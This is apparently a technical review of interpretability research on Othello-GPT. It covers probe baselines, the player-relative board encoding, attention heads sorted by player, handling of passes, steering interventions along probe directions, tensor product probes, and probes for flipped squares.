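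Garg ran the released Othello-GPT on 1,000 games of random legal moves and took eight random positions from each game. With 64 squares per position, this gave 512,000 cases. Garg used 60% of the games to train the decoders, 20% to choose among decoders and layers, and 20% for the final test, with the same split for the floors and the probes. For each floor, Garg tried both linear and more flexible decoders and kept whichever did best on the games reserved for choosing.

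A linear probe reaches an accuracy of 0.74 on absolute labels (black or white) and 0.99 on player-relative labels (mine or theirs). A nonlinear probe reaches 0.89 on absolute labels. The table shows the baseline accuracies and how much of the gap between baseline and perfect accuracy each probe closes.

| What the floor's decoder knows | Floor, absolute labels | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Floor, player-relative labels | Linear probe |
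|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and the square's position | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 0.62 | 96% |
| Also the last four moves and who made them | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −30% | 45% | 0.81 | 92% |

With absolute labels, the linear probe scores 0.74, which is worse than a decoder that has no access to the model and ignores every flip. The score is therefore no evidence that the model tracks the board. With player-relative labels, a linear probe on the same model closes 92% of the gap between nearly the same baseline and a perfect score. The baseline decoder identifies the right owner for only 65% of discs, so placement alone cannot explain the probe's success.

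The comparison is slightly unfair to the linear probe for colour, because the floor of 0.80 comes from a flexible decoder that can multiply. A linear decoder given the same description reaches only 0.76 for colour, though it reaches 0.80 for ownership. The exclusive-or limits this decoder too, because the description records who placed each disc relative to the player about to move. Against this fairer floor, the probe falls short by about two points instead of six.

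Garg also gave a linear probe the description and the model's activations together. Adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.001 for colour but raised it from 0.81 to 0.99 for ownership. The gain for ownership shows that the activations contain information about flips, although the colour result alone could suggest otherwise. The exclusive-or explains how both results can come from the same network.

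The nonlinear probe's 45% probably has more to do with the small training sample than with how much of the board a nonlinear probe can recover from the model. Garg notes that the sample was smaller than in the original work, which makes the probe accuracies lower bounds. The 2022 nonlinear probe reached 98.3% accuracy. With a floor of 80%, that would recover about 91% of the headroom, close to the linear probe's share with player-relative labels.

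A decoder that guessed at flips would also raise the floor and lower every probe's share of the headroom. Garg's richest description leaves out flips, but a decoder could guess some of them by rules of thumb, for instance that a disc in a corner never changes colour or that an old disc in the centre probably has. Garg did not test such a decoder, so the 92% measures what the probe adds to a record of who placed each disc. The probe's advantage over good rules of thumb could be smaller.

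## Why the current player's view suits a model that predicts both sides

Othello-GPT can predict every legal move without working out which discs are black, because a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent. Both Nanda and Hazineh and colleagues explain the player-relative code this way. Their explanation rests on the fact that the rules treat the colours alike and the model uses the same weights on both players' turns, so it can use one detector instead of one for each colour.

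### The rules without colours

If every disc on an Othello board changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal squares stay the same. In the earlier notation, $c$ is the colour, $p$ is the player to move and $r = pc$ is the player-relative label. Player $p$ may play on an empty square if, in some direction, one or more squares with $c = -p$ lead to a square with $c = p$. Multiplying every label by $p$ turns this into a run of squares with $r = -1$ that leads to a square with $r = +1$. This condition no longer contains $p$, so the player-relative board alone determines which squares are legal.

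It also determines what each move does. Suppose a player moves on square $s$ and flips the set of discs $F$. Let $e_s$ stand for a board with 1 on square $s$ and 0 everywhere else. The new player-relative board is

$$r' = -\Big(r + e_s + 2\sum_{j \in F} e_j\Big)$$

Adding 1 makes the empty square "mine", adding 2 turns each flipped disc from "theirs" into "mine", and the minus sign switches to the other player's view. A pass only reverses the sign, so $r' = -r$. Anyone can replay a whole game this way without knowing who is Black. In absolute labels the update is $c' = c + p\,(e_s + 2\sum_{j \in F} e_j)$, which requires knowing whose turn it is, both to set the sign of the change and to work out which discs flip.

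Training therefore never rewards Othello-GPT for representing a disc's colour as such. The network could still store colours and combine them with the turn whenever it needs to, so the case for a player-relative code depends on how much extra computation that would take.

### One detector for both players

A transformer applies the same weights at every move in the sequence, so a neuron that finds legal moves for Black also runs on White's turns. Neuron 1393, which gave Nanda the idea of the encoding, can work for both players because it responds to "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white. Nanda compared the neuron's input weights with the probe's directions and found that it mostly responds to C1 being empty, D2 being "theirs" and E3 being "mine" (numbering squares from one, as before). The neuron's output strongly raises the score for C1, the move that this arrangement makes legal.

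With absolute labels, the same job takes two detectors, and each needs an extra condition.

| Labels | Whose moves it finds | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Player-relative | Both players' | C1 empty, D2 theirs, E3 mine |
| Absolute | Black's | C1 empty, D2 white, E3 black, Black to move |
| Absolute | White's | C1 empty, D2 black, E3 white, White to move |

A single neuron cannot fire in both of the absolute cases without also firing in others. Suppose C1 is empty and the neuron fires when $a p + b\,c_{D2} + d\,c_{E3} + t$ is positive. The two cases have opposite values of $p$, $c_{D2}$ and $c_{E3}$, so their scores add up to $2t$. If both scores are positive, $t$ must be positive. The other six combinations with discs on D2 and E3 form three pairs of opposites, and each pair's scores also add up to $2t$. At least one score in each pair is therefore positive, so the neuron fires in at least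 three cases where it should not.

The saving applies to every line along which a player can outflank discs. A pattern like the one for neuron 1393 consists of an empty square, a direction and a number of discs to outflank. There are 960 such patterns on the board, leaving out the four central squares, which are never empty. Separate detectors for Black and White would double that to 1,920.

Othello-GPT has room for that many, since each of its eight layers has 2,048 neurons, so a shortage of neurons can't be why the model shares detectors. More plausibly, it shares them because a shared detector learns from every turn of every game, while a detector for one colour learns from only half the turns. Training would then tend to favour shared detectors even in a network with neurons to spare, though this is a conjecture.

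The network could also use absolute labels more efficiently by storing colours, converting the board to player-relative labels once, and then applying the shared detectors. By the formula given earlier for a product of two signs, the conversion takes four hidden units per square, or 256 for the board. But the converted board would be in the residual stream, where a linear probe could find it. The efficiency of shared detectors thus explains why a player-relative board should exist somewhere in the network. The model lacks a readable black-and-white board simply because its predictions do not require one.

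Neuron 1393 is less simple than the table makes it look. The probe's directions account for 64% of its input, and it also slightly raises the score for D2, an occupied square where nobody can play. When Nanda plotted its activation over many positions, almost all the high values came from positions with the expected pattern, but many positions with the pattern gave negative values. The neuron may respond to the pattern only when some further condition is also met.

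*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later extended the search for such neurons to the whole network, describing each neuron by a decision tree over board features. Cao and colleagues report that the neurons this method links to outflanking are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, the same part of the network as neuron 1393.

### The cost of labels that change every turn

One advantage of absolute colours is that they rarely change. A disc stays black until someone flips it, whereas its player-relative label changes on nearly every turn. Cao and colleagues collected 1,000 moves from the early and middle game that each flipped exactly one disc, with an average of 25 other discs on the board. Such a move changes the absolute labels of only two squares, the one played and the one flipped. It changes an average of 26 player-relative labels, because the untouched discs all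 switch between "mine" and "theirs" and the newly filled square is no longer empty.

Othello-GPT computes the position after each move separately, in that move's own residual stream, so it doesn't have to go back and correct the labels on the previous turn's board. The "mine versus theirs" encoding would be a poor design for a program that keeps one board in memory and edits it after each move, because the program would have to relabel every disc each turn.

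The objection still has some force, because attention heads can read partly computed boards from earlier streams. A head might copy the previous move's board as a starting point, in which case absolute labels could stay as they are but player-relative labels would need reversing. The head can do this itself, because it multiplies whatever it reads by a matrix before adding it to the current stream. That matrix can reverse the "mine minus theirs" directions as easily as it can preserve them, so it can supply the minus sign in the update formula.

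Reading several earlier boards at once is harder, because the board from one move ago needs its sign reversed and the board from two moves ago does not. An attention head that averaged them would cancel much of the information, so a head has to keep the two players' turns separate.

### Attention heads tied to one player's moves

Many of Othello-GPT's attention heads keep the two players' moves apart. After move 20, when Black is about to play, a head tied to "my" moves attends to Black's moves (19, 17, 15 and so on). After move 21, when White is about to play, the same head attends to White's moves (20, 18, 16 and so on). Either way, it can use the same matrix to write "one of my discs was placed here" into the residual stream at the current position. A head tied to the opponent's moves does the same for "theirs". Together, these heads record whether the current player or the opponent placed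 each disc, and later steps then have to account for the flips.

The attention heads that Nanda and colleagues show alternate between attending to odd and even moves. A head that always attended to odd moves would collect Black's moves throughout the game, and so provide absolute labels. It would also be simpler, because its attention would depend only on the earlier move's place in the list, without any comparison with the current one. The alternation is therefore evidence for the player-relative code that doesn't depend on training a probe with the right labels.

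In the same paper, Nanda and colleagues traced the effect of these heads on a single square, A4. They took 4,569 partial games that included a move at A4, replaced that move with another one, and measured how much each first-layer head contributed to the probe's classification of A4 as empty or occupied. Different heads carried this information depending on whether the player about to move or the opponent had played there.

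Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads of their own eight-layer network by what they attend to. The table gives the percentage of each type.

| Layer | Current player's moves | Opponent's moves | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 12.7 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 78.3 |
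| 8 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 73.4 |

Heads tied to one player dominate the first six layers, where the probes for the player-relative board become steadily more accurate. They are much rarer in the last two layers, where accuracy has levelled off. The early heads attend to moves from the whole game, and the later heads mostly to recent moves. This division by layer is only approximate. The paper's text says that the first four layers contain only heads tied to one player, but its own figures for layers 1 and 2 contradict this.

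If the model uses the turn to sort the moves, changing its record of the turn early on should change its representation of the whole board. Baldwin tested this on a network of the same design. Baldwin first trained linear probes to predict the colour of the next player, with over 99% accuracy. There was one for every layer, including the late layers, where the nonlinear probe of 2022 would also have needed information about the turn. In a position with White to play, Baldwin then added the "black to play" direction to the residual stream after the first layer.

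Over the middle layers, the network gradually rebuilt the board that the probes read from the other player's side, with some mistakes. The final predictions were nearly all of Black's legal moves, plus two illegal ones. The method worked badly in the first few moves of a game but consistently later on. Even when Baldwin made the change after the third layer, the network could rebuild a fairly coherent board. Whose turn it is therefore affects how the network constructs the board, as well as which moves it finally predicts.

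### When a player has to pass

So far, "whose turn it is" could mean either turn parity or the player who actually moves next. The two can differ after a pass. Suppose Black plays move 41, White has no legal reply, and Black also plays move 42. Parity would assign move 42 to White and move 43 to Black, but Black plays move 42 and White is next to play. Parity stays wrong until a player passes again.

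Passes also disrupt the attention heads. In the same game, White plays move 43 and Black plays move 44. A head that attends to every second move back from move 44 covers moves 44 and 42, which Black played, and then moves 40, 38 and 36, which White played before the pass. A head that relied on parity alone would therefore mix the two players' moves.

The model gets no direct signal of a pass, because the 60-word vocabulary that Li and colleagues describe has no word for one. Nanda mentions a 61st token for passing, as do Cao and colleagues, but it never appears in the 990,623 random games that Cao and colleagues used. When a player has to pass in those games, the other colour moves twice in a row. To handle this, the model has to infer from the board that a player had no legal move.

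Nanda and colleagues labeled these positions by turn parity, while Baldwin labeled them by the player due to move. Cao and colleagues did the same as Baldwin, replaying each game to find that player.

On the original network, the best accuracy is 99.6% with parity labels and 99.5% with true-player labels. Both results can be right only if the labels rarely disagree in at least one of the test sets. Passes happen mostly near the end of the game, when discs cover about 85% of the board, and labelling for the wrong player reverses every disc's label. The labels can therefore disagree in at most about 0.5% of the positions in the 2023 test if the model follows the true player, or about 0.6% of those in the test by Cao and colleagues if it follows parity. The 2023 paper may have left out games with passes, as Nanda's first study did, which would explain its high score in either case.

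Garg found that Othello-GPT's top prediction was legal at 98.67% of positions just after a pass. At those positions, the player whose turn it would be by parity has no legal move, which is why the pass happened. A model that relied only on parity would have no legal square to predict, so Othello-GPT must take the pass into account somehow.

The model could handle a pass in two ways. It might relabel the board for the player who actually moves next, or it might keep the labels based on parity and switch to the opponent's legal moves when "mine" has none. The second method would often fail on the following moves, because parity would still be wrong but the player it indicates may have legal moves again. The model's top prediction is legal at 99.94% of all positions, so persistent errors of this kind are unlikely unless passes are very rare.

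A direct test would score a probe under both labellings, using only positions where they disagree. Whichever labelling the model follows, the other would be wrong for nearly every disc, so a small sample would be enough. The published figures don't separate these positions. Cao and colleagues dropped positions around a pass from several of their experiments, and Baldwin gives only overall accuracies. Baldwin's result of over 99% for the next player's colour would rule out parity only if parity is wrong more than 1% of the time.

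### Chess and Go

Game-playing programs often receive the board from the current player's side. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, takes one set of grids for the current player's pieces and another for the opponent's, with the board turned to face the current player. Its engineers chose this format, which is evidence that the player-relative view is useful, but not that a network would learn it by itself.

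The argument from shared detectors is weaker for a model trained on lists of chess moves than for Othello-GPT, because White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down. Swapping the colours and the turn leaves the legal moves unchanged only if the board is also mirrored from top to bottom. A detector for a pawn's first move would need to check e2 for White and e7 for Black, so relabelling the pieces as "mine" and "theirs" would not let one detector work for both players. The labels would still help with rooks, knights and bishops, which move the same way for both colours.

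Adam Karvonen trained such a chess model, and Cao and colleagues cite it among the networks whose board a linear probe can read. That result can distinguish a "white versus black" code from a "mine versus theirs" code only if a single probe was trained on both players' turns. If the probe covers only White's turns, "white" and "mine" mean the same thing, so either labelling will work.

Go is closer to Othello, because its rules for placing and capturing stones treat the colours alike without any mirroring. Nanda mentions that Haoxing Du made the same observation about "my" and "their" pieces when analysing Go-playing networks. But if those networks received their input in AlphaZero's format, the input already represented the board from the current player's view, whereas Othello-GPT received only a list of moves and had to construct that view.

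### A model that predicts only one side

The symmetry argument came after the discovery. Nanda and colleagues say in a footnote that the encoding is "perfectly 'sensible'" for the model "in hindsight". If the probes had found black and white instead, researchers could easily have explained that too, by pointing out that absolute colours are more stable. They therefore need to test the explanation with a prediction whose outcome they don't already know.

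One could test this explanation by training the same network on the same games but scoring its predictions only on Black's turns. Detectors that work for both players would then be unnecessary. All the Othello networks described so far learned to predict both sides, so we can't tell from them whether the player-relative code would disappear.

The useful evidence would come from White's turns. The two labellings differ only on those turns, and the network still computes a residual stream there that later positions can read. If the model uses this code because it lets both sides share detectors, we would not expect the labels to reverse on White's turns, and a single linear probe for black and white might work on every turn. If the labels still reversed, something else would have to be the cause, such as a tendency of attention heads to group moves by whether they are an odd or even number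 of places back.

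## The directions that carry the code, and whether the model uses them

A linear probe finds three directions for each square, one each for "empty", "mine" and "theirs". Two axes can hold the same information. Adding one of the probe's directions to the residual stream changes which moves Othello-GPT predicts.

### Two axes per square

The softmax depends only on the differences between the probe's three scores. Adding 10 to every score multiplies each $e^{z}$ by $e^{10}$, and this factor cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. A square with scores of 0.5 for "empty", 4.0 for "mine" and 1.0 for "theirs" therefore gets the same probabilities as one with 10.5, 14.0 and 11.0. Adding one vector to all three of a square's directions also shifts its scores equally, so the probabilities depend on only two differences between the directions.

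Nanda chose two that each answer a simple question:

$$d_{\text{owner}} = w_{\text{mine}} - w_{\text{theirs}}, \qquad d_{\text{empty}} = w_{\text{empty}} - \tfrac{1}{2}w_{\text{mine}} - \tfrac{1}{2}w_{\text{theirs}}$$

The $w$ vectors are the probe's own directions, which Nanda took from the probe for Black's turns. Let $A$ be the projection of the stream onto $d_{\text{owner}}$ and $E$ its projection onto $d_{\text{empty}}$. The probe labels the square "empty" when $E$ is greater than $|A|/2$. Otherwise, the label is "mine" if $A$ is positive and "theirs" if $A$ is negative. In the example above, $A = 3$ and $E = 0.5 - 2.5 = -2$, so the label is "mine".

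Nanda admitted that the formula for $d_{\text{empty}}$ was not very principled. Unequal weights for "mine" and "theirs" would also work, since they would only add a multiple of $d_{\text{owner}}$. Equal weights are a convention that treats the two players alike.

All 64 squares need an owner axis, but only 60 need an empty axis, because the four central squares are never empty. That makes 124 directions, though Nanda counts two per square, for a total of 128. If each direction had its own dimension, the board would take up about a quarter of the residual stream's 512 dimensions. Nanda considered this a large share, worthwhile only because legal moves depend so heavily on the board.

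The directions may well overlap, though, in which case the board would take up less room. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if it tolerates some interference between them, which is called superposition. Some overlap may even be useful. A corner can be filled only if at least one of its neighbours is, so evidence about whether the corner is empty is also evidence about its neighbours, and vice versa.

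Nanda points out that a probe direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.7 to the model's own might still classify squares well. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.) For instance, training puts little pressure on the probe to keep a square's two axes perpendicular, because the owner matters only when the square is filled.

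The directions stay fairly stable across layers. Nanda's probe, trained on the residual stream after the seventh layer, also worked well after the fifth without retraining, though less well after the fourth and the eighth. Nanda and colleagues later trained a separate probe at each layer and found that the probes' directions were similar.

### How the model marks empty squares

The model can find the empty squares from the list of moves alone, so an attention head only has to copy earlier moves into the residual stream at the current position.

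Nanda and colleagues checked for this by looking at the weights alone, without running any games. When a head attends to a move $m$, it takes the vector for that move and multiplies it by two matrices, $V_h$ and $O_h$, before adding the result to the stream. In the first layer, the head's message that somebody has played $m$ is therefore approximately

$$\text{played}_h(m) = \text{Emb}(m)\, V_h\, O_h$$

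where $\text{Emb}(m)$ is the vector for the move. They compared this message with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square and found an average cosine similarity of −0.862 over the 60 playable squares. By comparison, Cao and colleagues note that random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.035 in absolute value. The "empty" direction is thus close to the exact negative of "has been played".

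The probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from filled ones jumps at the same point in the network, from 76.8% before the first layer's attention heads to 98.9% just after them. A decoder could reach the lower figure with little more than the move number. If it always labeled the central squares filled, and labeled every other square empty for the first 30 moves and filled after that, it would be right on 76.2% of squares, averaged over the positions after 1 to 59 moves. Giving it the square filled by the latest move would raise this to about 77%. Nearly all the information about particular squares therefore comes from the attention heads.

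A head's attention weights add up to 1, so the "played" signal weakens as the game goes on. A head that attends equally to all of one player's moves gives each a weight of about 1/5 after 10 moves, but only 1/25 after 50. Nanda had guessed that the first layer's MLP might restore the signal to a constant strength. The 98.9% was measured on the residual stream before that MLP acts, so a probe doesn't need this correction, though the neurons that later use the "empty" axis might still benefit from it.

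### Changing a label by adding a vector

To test whether the model uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues changed the stream while the model was running:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{s,\text{label}}$$

Here $w_{s,\text{label}}$ is the probe's direction for the new label on square $s$, and $\alpha$ sets how strong the change is. Adding the "mine" direction turns an opponent's disc into the current player's, and adding the "empty" direction erases a disc. If the model uses the directions as the probe does, it should then predict moves that are legal on the altered board.

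They ran 1,000 test cases and measured error the same way as in the 2022 experiments. The table gives the average number of errors in the predicted legal moves.

| Change to the board | No intervention | Gradient method with the nonlinear probe | Adding one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a direction works at least as well as the step-by-step gradient method of 2022 and is far simpler, but the gap between their average errors, 0.10 and 0.12, is tiny. If the altered board has $N$ legal squares, the test takes the model's $N$ highest-scoring squares as its predictions. Each wrong square therefore adds two errors, because it also leaves out a legal square. An average of 0.10 means that at most one position in 20 had any error, and the gradient method misplaced only ten more squares per 1,000 positions.

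The test also doesn't measure the model's confidence, because it only ranks the squares. In Nanda's first trials, squares that became legal through an intervention tended to score lower than squares that had been legal all along. The test would still count them as correct predictions if they outranked the illegal squares.

Nanda and colleagues varied which layers they altered and found that the change works reliably only when it is made in several layers. This is probably because later layers can restore the original board, as Li and colleagues had already seen. In one of their examples, they flipped the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and one layer later the probe read its original colour again. When they repeated the change at each layer, the model stopped undoing it after a few layers. They had altered only the stream at the latest move, so the streams at earlier moves still described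 the original game, and attention heads could bring that information back. Nanda and colleagues also suggest that later parts of the network may compensate for a disturbance, as other researchers have observed in language models. Their results fit either explanation.

### Boards that a probe can read but the model does not use

Even a single change at the right depth can be enough. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained an Othello network of the original size and changed the stream at one layer at a time. Their linear method makes the smallest change that produces the desired probe reading. They scored the network's predictions on the squares whose legality the change affects, using an index that runs from −1, when the predictions match the original board, to +1, when they match the altered one.

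The method worked best after the fourth and fifth layers, where the index reached +0.82. It failed from the sixth layer onwards, even though the probes kept getting slightly more accurate up to the eighth. By then the network has apparently already used the board to compute features of its prediction, so changing the board no longer changes them.

Brodjian and colleagues tested this explanation by preventing the later layers from attending to earlier moves. Blocking this attention in only the last two layers raised the model's prediction loss by 0.013 nats (its average loss is about 2.03), while blocking it from the fifth layer or earlier onward raised the loss by more than 0.258. So the last layers can work almost entirely from information already gathered at the current move.

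Hazineh and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2023 by another method. They took two possible next moves from the same position, played one, and changed the stream to represent the board that the other would have produced. Changes in the middle layers made the predictions resemble those for the other move, but changes in the last two layers had no visible effect. The method worked less well late in the game, and they suggested that the model might rely on simpler cues there. But when Nanda and colleagues altered many layers, they got 0.11 errors after move 30, compared with 1.99 without a change. The model therefore still uses the board late in the game, though it may also have simpler ways to find moves.

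The clearest cases in which a probe can read the board but the model doesn't use it come from games with simpler rules. Brodjian and colleagues trained the same kind of network on three such variants and tried to change one disc's owner in each. The probe scores in the table give the proportion by which the probe reduces errors, compared with always guessing each square's most common label.

| Where a player may move | Do discs flip? | Probe score from the move list | Probe score from the network | Best index for the linear method |
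|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | Yes | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 |
| Next to any of the player's own discs | Yes | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 |
| Next to any of the player's own discs | No | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard rules | No | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 |

In the last variant, a probe reads the board perfectly, but the intervention has no effect. Without flips, a given square always gets the same colour under standard placement, whatever the order of play. The model can therefore determine which moves are legal without storing who owns each disc. The probe still reads ownership because ownership follows from which squares are filled and whose turn it is, and the probe does equally well on an untrained network.

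The other game without flips shows that a failed intervention can also mislead. Legal moves there still depend on who owns which discs, so the network must use that information. Brodjian and colleagues could change a disc's owner by replacing the whole stream at one layer with a vector computed from the altered board, as long as they fitted the computation to a single point in the game. This method reached +0.86. The probe's directions were evidently the wrong ones to change, even though they gave an accurate reading.

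In standard Othello, both tests succeed in the middle layers. The probe there recovers much more of the board than it could from the move list, and changing the residual stream along the probe's directions changes the predicted moves as the rules require.

### Square vectors and label vectors

Nothing in the linear probe's design links any of its 192 directions to one another, such as "mine on C4" to "mine on C5" or to "theirs on C4". Lee and colleagues asked whether the directions nonetheless share a structure. They used a tensor product representation, a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing symbolic structures in neural networks.

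The scheme gives each square $s$ a vector $r_s$ and each label $c$ a vector $f_c$. To record that a square has a certain label, it multiplies every entry of the square vector by every entry of the label vector, which produces a small matrix. It then adds up these matrices for the whole board:

$$B = \sum_{s} r_s f_{y(s)}^{\top}$$

where $y(s)$ is the label on square $s$. Lee and colleagues call $B$ the binding matrix, because it records which label goes with which square. To get the score for label $c$ on square $s$, the decoder multiplies the matrix by both vectors:

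$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

Take a toy board with two squares, whose vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Let the label vectors be $(-1, 0)$ for "empty", $(0.5, 0.87)$ for "mine" and $(0.5, -0.87)$ for "theirs". If the first square is "mine" and the second is empty, then

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.87 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by the first square's vector picks out the top row. That row's dot products with the three label vectors are about −0.5 for "empty", 1.0 for "mine" and −0.5 for "theirs", so the decoder outputs "mine". The second square doesn't affect this result because the two square vectors are perpendicular. With more squares than dimensions, the square vectors can't all be perpendicular, so the squares interfere with one another a little.

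Othello-GPT supplies only its residual stream $h$, so the probe has to learn how to get a binding matrix from it. It does this with a set of weighted sums, $B = M(h)$, and learns $M$, the square vectors and the label vectors together. The version that Lee and colleagues study most closely has 52 dimensions for square vectors and 2 for label vectors. Its weights number

$$64 \times 52 + 3 \times 2 + 52 \times 2 \times 512 = 56{,}582$$

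or about 57.5% of the linear probe's 98,304. On the stream after the seventh layer, it still reaches 99% accuracy. Cao and colleagues trained a probe of the same size with their own procedure and read the stream after the sixth layer. It labelled 99.20% of squares correctly, compared with 99.37% for a linear probe.

For all its extra structure, this is still a linear probe. Once training has fixed the square and label vectors, each score is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the stream, so each square and label has an effective direction:

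$$\tilde{w}_{s,c} = M^{\top}\,\text{vec}(r_s f_c^{\top})$$

Here "vec" flattens the matrix into one long vector. The probe has 192 directions, like the ordinary one, but they all have to be built from shared parts. It reads the whole board from $52 \times 2 = 104$ projections, fewer than the 124 that separate axes would need, so the board fits into a somewhat smaller part of the stream than Nanda's count suggests.

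The label vectors match the two axes that Nanda had chosen by hand. When Lee and colleagues plotted them along the directions in which they vary most, one axis separated "empty" from the other two labels and the second separated "current" from "opponent". The probe needs at least two dimensions. With only one, the labels would be points on a line, and one of the two end points would always score highest, so the probe could never output the middle label.

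This agreement is weaker evidence about Othello-GPT than it may seem. Two dimensions are enough for any three-way softmax, whatever the network stores. The three label vectors can also be stretched, rotated or shifted together without changing the probabilities, provided $M$ changes to compensate, and such changes can turn any triangle into any other. When Cao and colleagues repeated the training from different random starts, the angle between two of the label vectors went from 131.3° to 104.5° while the accuracy stayed constant. They therefore plot differences between scores, which do not depend on these arbitrary choices.

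The square vectors are more informative because 64 squares have to share 52 dimensions. With 64 dimensions, each square could have its own, and the probe would just be the ordinary linear probe in another form. Lee and colleagues confirm that its effective directions then match the linear probe's almost perfectly. The match remains close with 56 dimensions, where the two probes are no longer equivalent. They also built a version with separate row and column vectors, but gave each kind eight dimensions. That is enough for the probe to treat every square independently, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents rows and columns.

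Another possible explanation is that the 192 directions lie close to a lower-dimensional space, in which case any compression would work. To check, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the trained linear probe's directions as mixtures of the $k$ shared directions that best approximate them. With $k = 80$, this low-rank fit has about as many parameters as the tensor product probe but is only 85% accurate. It reaches 99% at $k = 120$, with about 50% more parameters.

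The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the added structure. The tensor product probe mixes 104 shared directions, not 80, and saves parameters by restricting how it combines them. It also had an advantage because training adjusted all its parts to predict the board, whereas the low-rank fit only approximates a finished probe's weights. A probe trained from the start with 80 shared directions might do better than 85%.

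The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, which isn't part of the model's input. For each square with n neighbours, Lee and colleagues found the n other squares with the most similar vectors. About 60% of these were true neighbours, and most of the rest shared the square's row, column or diagonal.

They then measured how well the distance between two squares predicts the similarity of their vectors. They grouped all 2,016 pairs by how many rows and columns apart the squares are, and predicted each pair's cosine similarity from its group's average. These predictions explained 54% of the variation in similarity (R-squared = 0.54).

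Some of this geometry might come from the probe's design or from patterns in ordinary games rather than from Othello-GPT, so Lee and colleagues trained two more probes for comparison.

| What the probe was trained on | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Real boards in an artificial code, with a random vector for each square and label | 0.24 |
| Boards with each square's label drawn at random | 0.03 |

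The probe's design alone produces almost no board-like geometry. Real boards produce some, as the 0.24 shows, presumably because the labels of nearby squares are correlated. The rest must come from how Othello-GPT arranges its activations, though nobody has traced which part of its computation is responsible. These baselines matter more than the raw 0.54 because the square vectors are no more uniquely determined than the label vectors. Stretching the square vectors can also change their similarities without changing the probe's answers, but this is equally true of all three probes.

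Li and colleagues had seen hints of this layout in 2022. They plotted the weights of their probes for black and white, drew lines between neighbouring squares, and got a shape roughly like the board's grid. The same plot for an untrained network was more jumbled.

Lee and colleagues also used their probe to change the board. To give square $s$ a new label, they replaced the old label vector in its part of the binding matrix:

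$$\Delta B = r_s\,(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^{\top}$$

They converted this change back into a vector in the residual stream and added it at every layer. This time they counted a move as predicted if the model gave it a probability above 1%. The average number of errors was close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once by adding the vectors. But they tried a range of strengths for every test position, so these results are closer to a best case than results from a single fixed strength would be.

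Adding the ordinary linear probe's directions worked about as well. The two probes have nearly the same effective directions, so these experiments can't show whether the model itself represents squares and labels separately. Lee and colleagues show that the linear directions can be factored into square and label vectors, but they explicitly leave open whether Othello-GPT computes with those vectors or merely has activations that can be described this way.

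## Flipped squares and legal squares as linear features

Linear probes can also read from Othello-GPT's residual stream which discs the latest move flipped and which squares are legal for the player about to move. An ordinary Othello program would compute both from the board. The flips are a weighted sum of two successive boards and the latest move, but no weighted sum of the board labels can pick out the legal squares.

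### A probe for flipped squares

Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell whether the latest move had flipped the disc on each square. Accuracy is a poor measure of this probe because most squares are not flipped on any given move. If a move flips two discs, a probe that always answers "not flipped" is right on 62 of 64 squares, or 97%, but misses both flips.

They used the F1 score instead, which gives no credit for squares that the probe correctly leaves alone. It combines precision $P$, the share of the probe's "flipped" answers that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the real flips that the probe finds:

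$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A probe that never answers "flipped" scores 0. A probe that finds 97 of 100 flips and raises three false alarms scores 97%.

The flipped-square probe scores 74.8% in the first column of the paper's results and peaks at 97.1% in the sixth. The columns are probably off by one layer, as they seem to be for the player-relative probe, which was trained the same way. If so, 74.8% is the score after the first layer, and the peak comes after the sixth.

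Some information about flips may appear even earlier. In the network for the 6 by 6 board, alfredclwong found that the vector for each move already leans towards "theirs" on the squares that the move might capture. The vector for B2 does not lean towards "theirs" on A1, even though the two squares often hold the same colour, because a move at B2 cannot capture a corner.

To test whether the model uses the "flipped" direction, Nanda and colleagues picked a random square that the latest move had flipped and subtracted its direction from the residual stream. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on a board where that disc had not been flipped and still belonged to the player about to move. The predictions had an average of 0.486 errors, compared with 1.686 without the subtraction. The subtraction removed 71% of the errors, whereas adding a label direction removed 96%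 in a separate test.

This test doesn't establish that the model uses flips as a separate feature. Every flipped disc is "theirs", so the probe's "flipped" direction may well contain some of the "theirs minus mine" direction. Subtracting the "flipped" direction would then change the disc's owner directly. A stricter test would remove this overlap before subtracting, but the paper doesn't report one.

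### Two boards and the flips between them

A move reverses the label of every disc already on the board except those it flips, which stay "theirs". Solving the update formula given earlier for the flips gives a form that none of the papers uses:

$$f = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r + r' + e_s)$$

As before, $r$ and $r'$ are the labels before and after the move and $e_s$ marks the square just played. The new term $f$ is 1 on each flipped square and 0 elsewhere.

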